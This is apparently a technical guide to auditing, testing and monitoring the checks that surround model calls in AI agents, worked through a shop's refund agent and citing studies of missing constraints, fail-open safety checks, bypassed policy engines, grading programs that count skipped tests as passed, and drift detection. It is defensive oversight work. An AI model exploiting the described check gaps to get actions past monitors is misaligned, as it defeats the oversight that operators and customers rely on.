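This rule would reject a refund of the vase's price for the lamp, and a refund of 4,500 cents for the whole order. It assumes one of each item and no partial refunds. The agent could still name the vase as the damaged item and request 2,000 cents, so a reviewer has to compare the `item_id` with the customer's message. This check is narrower than deciding whether the refund is right, and it can be done in a few seconds.

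## Testing the checks and monitoring them in use

The guarantee on refunds holds only if the checks work as intended and no request can bypass them. A team can start by reading the code around each model call, but missing checks are harder to notice than existing ones. Weng and colleagues developed a method for finding missing checks and applied it to 40 popular open-source agents, whose code calls a model in 496 places.

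### Comparing the code with what it needs

An analyst who reads the code first tends to inherit its omissions. Weng and colleagues therefore divided the work among four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. The first agent read the code around a call and described what the call is for, leaving out how the program checks the reply.
2. The second saw only this description and listed the constraints the call needs. It could include a constraint only if it could name a failure that would otherwise happen.
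3. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints it contains.
4. The fourth compared the two lists.

Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgements. They checked every needed constraint without looking at the code, and they also checked a sample of the constraints found in the code.

The study sorts constraints into three levels of assurance, according to what it would take to break them:

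| Level | Meaning | Example from the shop | Share of the 5,017 constraints in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The program asks the model to comply and never verifies it | The prompt forbids refunds above what the customer paid | 22% |
| Code-checked | The program tests a value and rejects or repairs a bad one | Rule 4 compares the amount with the payment | 70.5% |
| Capability-bound | The model has no means of breaking the constraint | The agent that writes product descriptions has no connection to the payment tool | 7.6% |

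A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug.

Of the 2,699 needed constraints, 63% were unmet, and only 26 of 492 call sites (5.3%) met all of theirs. Yet 82% of the call sites had checks in code both before and after the call, so only counting checks would have made these agents look well protected.

"Unmet" is a strict standard because it includes constraints that the code partly enforced, for example on some paths but not others. These made up 39% of the needed constraints. Another 15% were missing, 5% conflicted with what the code allowed, and the code enforced 4% too late or too weakly. The 5.3% follows largely from the 63%. A typical task given to a model needed four constraints, and if each had an independent 37% chance of being met, all four would be met only about 2% of the time.

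The gaps were most common after the call, where 72% of the needed constraints were unmet. Of the constraints that programs did place on replies, 97% were checks in code, but much of this code cleaned up replies or recovered from errors. Only 114 constraints tested whether a value was on a list or within a range.

STORM's topic check is one of these weak checks, since it approves any reply that doesn't begin with "No". The code does reject the topic if it raises an exception, so its programmers had thought about failure. A safer test would approve only the answer that the prompt asks for:

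```python
if response.startswith("No"): reject       # STORM's test, simplified
if response.strip() != "Yes.": reject      # a safer test
```

Ten patterns account for 99% of the gaps. The examples here show what each would look like in the refund agent:

| Pattern | Gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked call inputs | 330 | The orchestrator calls the model with an empty customer message |
| Unchecked content | 253 | It accepts a reason that cites a photo nobody opened |
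| Partial format check | 249 | The schema lacks `required` |
| Underspecified prompt | 242 | The prompt doesn't explain when to escalate |
| Fail-open handling | 146 | The refund database times out and the code pays anyway |
| Unvalidated action | 138 | The orchestrator runs any tool the model names, including ones it never offered |
| Path-dependent check | 101 | The rules run on claims from the website but not on claims by email |
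| Faulty request assembly | 93 | Nothing in the prompt separates the customer's message from the shop's instructions |
| Over-broad authority | 90 | The agent can change prices as well as issue refunds |
| Prompt-only check | 43 | The refund limit appears only in the prompt |

Weng and colleagues found fail-open handling in an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The check uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code returns "allow". Two later guards would block the call if the check reported an error, but it never reports one.

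Most of the 1,697 gaps could do little harm, but the researchers linked 114 of them to 60 mechanisms through which a bad reply could have a harmful effect. In run-time tests, 38 of the 60 triggered. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped all 38 in their original form, though some risk remained for 15 of them. For 15 of the 22 mechanisms that never triggered, the model or its provider had declined to produce the harmful value, so switching models could remove that protection.

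The 63% figure depends on a judgement about what each call needs, and other analysts might draw up somewhat different lists. The first AI agent could also have let details of the code into its descriptions. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this, but excluding them changed the result by less than one percentage point. The gap between 82% and 5.3% is large enough that it would remain even if analysts disagreed about many individual constraints.

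A shop can use the same method without AI agents. Someone who has never seen the code reads the refund policy and writes down what must never happen. A programmer then looks for the line of code that enforces each item. If the policy forbids refunds after the return period, the programmer will find no line that enforces that rule.

### Testing with known outputs

An audit can show that a rule exists, but the team has to run the rule to learn whether it works. In a test, the team replaces the model's reply with an output that it already knows the rule should accept or reject. A dummy payment provider records every call it receives.

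| Output | Expected result |
|---|---|
| "Done, I've refunded the customer" | `parse_error` |
| A refund with an extra `refund_to` member | `schema_error` |
| A refund for order `"A-1042\n"` | `schema_error` |
| A refund of 18,000 cents on a 4,500-cent order | `rule_breach` |
| A refund on another customer's order | `rule_breach` |
| A correct refund while the order database is down | `check_unavailable` |
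| A correct refund of 1,800 cents | Accepted, with one payment |
| A refund of exactly 50,000 cents on a larger order | Accepted, with one payment |
| An escalation with no order number | Accepted, with no payment |

For each bad output, the test should confirm that the log contains one rejection event with the right code and that the dummy provider received no call. Checking the provider matters because a program can reject an action and still carry it out. In Skyvern, a browser agent that Weng and colleagues examined, a policy engine denied forbidden clicks, but the code that performed the clicks never read its decision. The database test should also produce no payment.

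Each bad test output should differ from an acceptable one in a single respect. If the output with `refund_to` also lacked a reason, the validator would reject it even after someone had deleted `unevaluatedProperties`, so the test would still pass.

The team can check its test cases with mutation testing, which means deliberately damaging the contract. The team removes one keyword or rule at a time and reruns the tests, at least one of which should fail. If the team deletes `maxLength` from the order number in a Python system and every test still passes, the tests lack a case like `"A-1042\n"`, which the pattern alone would let through.

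*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this technique to programs that grade AI agents in existing benchmarks. It dropped 45 of its 267 initial tasks because of defects in the source material, including 35 in which the grading program counted skipped tests as passed. For the remaining 222 tasks, it made 1,410 deliberate changes to the grading programs, such as removing a check, and its test cases exposed every one.

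Tests on a programmer's computer don't show whether the check is switched on in the live system. To find out, the team can send a known bad output through the live system every hour, using a fictitious customer and the payment provider's test mode, and raise an alarm if no rejection event appears.

When the team upgrades its validator library, it can also test the new version on stored outputs, which should get the same verdicts as before. Verma revalidated all 4,396 stored outputs from the study of nine models and got the original verdict every time.

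### False rejections

A check that rejects every output will pass any test that uses only bad outputs, so the team also has to measure how many good outputs the check rejects. The risk of rejecting good outputs grows when a model writes the check. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write checks for their 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the checks rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, wrote checks that accepted 67% of valid solutions.

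In the records the researchers analysed in detail, about nine in ten false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to a task. The models could test their checks first, but their tests often relied on the same mistaken assumptions. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools and left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed. Its own test solution didn't use the lookup, so the test didn't expose the omission, and the finished check rejected all nine valid solutions.

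Someone other than the check's author should use the policy to write the test cases that the check should accept. These should include unusual outputs that the policy allows, such as members in a different order, an amount exactly at the limit, or a missing optional member.

False rejections can even look like successes. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested a program that checks what one agent hands to the next, using six simulated business workflows with planted errors. The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six. An audit then found that the scoring for three of them had treated any early stop as a prevented error. Elina read the records of all 94 stops and classed 35 of them (37%) as false alarms, all caused by defects in the checks:

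| False alarms | Cause |
|---|---|
| 22 | State left over from earlier trials switched the checks to their strictest setting, where they overlooked evidence the agents had supplied |
| 8 | The check treated a legitimately empty answer, such as no known allergies, as missing |
| 4 | The check compared a correct denial of an insurance claim with the amount due on a valid claim |
| 1 | The check read numbers of transactions as tax rates |

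When Elina counted these stops as failed work, the workflows with checks scored lower than those without in four of the six cases.

Elina recommends starting in a warning mode, in which the program logs what it would have stopped but lets the work continue. The shop could do this for a new rule, such as one on the return period, and review the logged cases before enforcing it. Meanwhile, it should keep enforcing the four existing rules, since a warning about 18,000 cents would not stop the payment.

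Two different rates describe false rejections, and they can be far apart. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a final check on retail tasks rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). Of its 99 rejections, 84% were right. But more than half of the results in that test were wrong. Suppose the same check ran on 1,000 results of which only 50 were wrong:

| | Number | Rejected |
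|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 50 | 30 |
| Correct results | 950 | 165 |

Now 165 of the 195 rejections, or 85%, would be mistakes. A check can look accurate on a test set full of bad outputs even if most of the outputs it rejects in daily use are good. The shop can estimate its own percentage by having a person review a random sample of live rejections.

### How much a rejection rate varies by chance

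The log has to record accepted outputs as well as rejected ones, because the team needs the total number checked to calculate a rejection rate. If the orchestrator usually rejects 2% of 1,000 outputs a day, or 20, and one day rejects 40, the team needs that day's total to tell whether the rate has risen.

If each output fails independently with probability p, the number of rejections among n outputs has the standard deviation

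√(np(1 − p)) = √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 4.4

Forty rejections is 20 above the average, or about 4.5 standard deviations. A day with 40 or more would happen by chance about once in 60 years, so the team should look for a cause. Teams commonly raise an alarm at three standard deviations, which here means more than 33 rejections or fewer than 7. The lower limit is useful because a sudden fall may mean that someone has switched off a check.

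This calculation fails if rejections cluster. Suppose each failing case is retried three times, producing four rejections. The usual 20 rejections then come from an average of five cases, and 40 come from ten. Ten or more failing cases would occur by chance on about 3% of days, or roughly once a month, so 40 rejections in a day would be ordinary in this system but alarming in one where rejections are independent.

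Counting each case once, by its first attempt, removes the clustering that retries cause. Other clusters remain, such as 15 customers complaining about the same faulty batch of lamps. The team can allow for these by using the day-to-day variation in its log instead of the formula. Verma dealt with related attempts by resampling whole questions, each with all its attempts, 2,000 times and measuring how much the failure rate varied.

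The mix of failures can also change while the total stays steady, so the team should apply the same limits to each rejection code. Tracking many codes will produce more false alarms, and rare codes need to be counted over periods longer than a day.

### What zero rejections can mean

Suppose the team tests a new prompt on 30 cases and sees no rejections. If the true rejection rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

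p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

An agent that breaks the contract almost one time in ten would still pass all 30 cases in one out of every 20 tests.

| Outputs with no rejection | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For larger samples with no failures, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper limit on the failure rate. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with computer networks, uses this rule to plan its tests and concludes that claiming a failure rate below 1% requires a few hundred runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the general method for k failures, which sets the limit at the rate where k or fewer failures would have a 5% probability. One rejection in 30 outputs, instead of none, raises the limit from 9.5% to 14.9%.

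A percentage without a sample size can't support such a calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported 0% may not mean zero events if the report leaves out the number of trials and how the figure was rounded.

Dos Santos Filho reported zero rejections in both projects run with ESAA, an architecture in which software-writing agents work through a log and an orchestrator. He took this as a sign that the required output format was enough to keep the agents within the protocol. The first project had nine tasks, so if each produced one output, zero rejections is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 28%.

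The second project had 30 completed tasks in its log, which would give a limit of 9.5% if the log could have contained a rejection. ESAA's full list of 15 event types includes `output.rejected`. But the second project used a simplified list, and its log contains only five types:

| Event | Count |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator sets up the task list | 1 |
| A task becomes ready | 17 |
| An agent claims a task | 30 |
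| An agent completes a task | 30 |
| A phase of the project ends | 8 |

These account for all 86 events. Dos Santos Filho argues that a reader can infer the omitted internal events from the sequence of claims and completions, but a reader can't infer rejections this way. If the orchestrator had rejected an agent's first output and accepted its second, the log would contain the same single claim and single completion. The count of zero rejections may be correct, but it can't support a limit of 9.5% unless the simplified log had a way to record a rejection.

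Elsewhere, a zero can have several other explanations, each with its own test:

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The schema or rules are too loose | Submit known bad outputs and remove keywords one at a time |
| Some outputs bypass the check | Compare the payment provider's records with the log of accepted outputs |
| Constrained decoding blocks invalid outputs | Run some cases without it and leave their effects unapplied |
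| Other code repairs outputs first | Compare the model's exact text with the object the validator received |
| An earlier check rejects the bad outputs | Count how many outputs reach each check |
| The orchestrator doesn't log rejections | Send a known bad output through the live system |

A validator's default settings can make it too loose. Verma ran Pydantic in its default mode, which ignores undeclared fields, so the study could not have recorded a rejection for one. Elina adds two other reasons why a test with planted errors may produce no rejections. The test may never create the error that a rule is meant to catch, or the agent may notice the error and correct it before the check runs. A team can credit the agent with keeping to its contract only after ruling out all of these explanations.

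### Watching the values

Even a zero that the team has investigated in this way covers only what the contract checks. Suppose the refund agent used to refund 60% of claims, decline 25% and escalate 15%. After a model update, it refunds 75%, declines 10% and escalates 15%. Every output still conforms to the schema and passes the rules.

tianpan.co's *The JSON Schema Your Output Passed and Your Downstream Consumer Rejected* describes an invented case of this kind, in which a model upgrade raises the share of support tickets marked "high" priority from 5% to 35%. Validity stays at 100%, and the staff who handle urgent tickets can't keep up.

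Real models have also changed without warning. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 reported changes in how it followed instructions and wrote code, although OpenAI had announced no update. Reports on developer forums revealed the change after about a week, and no monitoring alert had fired. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several Claude models in a small manual test and found more drift in structured JSON tasks than in SQL or authentication code. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on the first day and failed one the next day.

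A team can measure a shift in the mix of actions with the Population Stability Index. If pᵢ is the old share of action i and qᵢ the new one, the index is

Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

For the refund agent, this gives 0.15 × ln(0.75 / 0.60) − 0.15 × ln(0.10 / 0.25) + 0 = 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.1 call for a closer look and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that this index has become standard in monitoring tools for categories, as has the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous quantities. For refund amounts, that test would measure the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions.

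Neither measure can tell whether the agent or its customers changed. A bad batch of lamps would also raise the share of refunds. To separate the two causes, the team can run the old and new versions of the system on the same fixed set of cases. *RADE* (2026) defines drift as the probability that the two versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Suppose that on 200 cases the new version changes six refunds to declines and six declines to refunds. The overall mix stays the same, but D is 12/200, or 6%, and the team has 12 cases to inspect. Some of the changes may be improvements. Others may be random variation, which the team can estimate by running the old version twice and comparing the results. Fixed model versions, if the provider offers them, make the comparison easier to control. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using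 them and rerunning the tests after every model update.

*RADE* also warns that D misses changes in content when the outcome type stays the same. If the new version refunds 2,000 cents for the 1,800-cent lamp, D misses the error because both versions chose `refund`. Someone has to compare the values with the right answer, on the fixed cases and on a random sample of accepted outputs from daily use.

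A larger sample is likely to reveal an error sooner. If 2% of accepted refunds are wrong, a review of 20 a day has a 33% chance of including at least one error on any given day and an 87% chance over five days. Declines need their own sample because no boundary rule protects the customer from a wrong decline.

Reviewers can miss errors too, particularly when an output looks tidy and the agent's reason sounds plausible. They should read the customer's message and the order and decide the case themselves before they see the agent's decision. The team can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting wrong but schema-valid refunds in the review queue, as Gurram planted wrong values in agents' tool calls. If reviewers catch eight of ten planted errors, the sample probably contains about a quarter more errors than they report.
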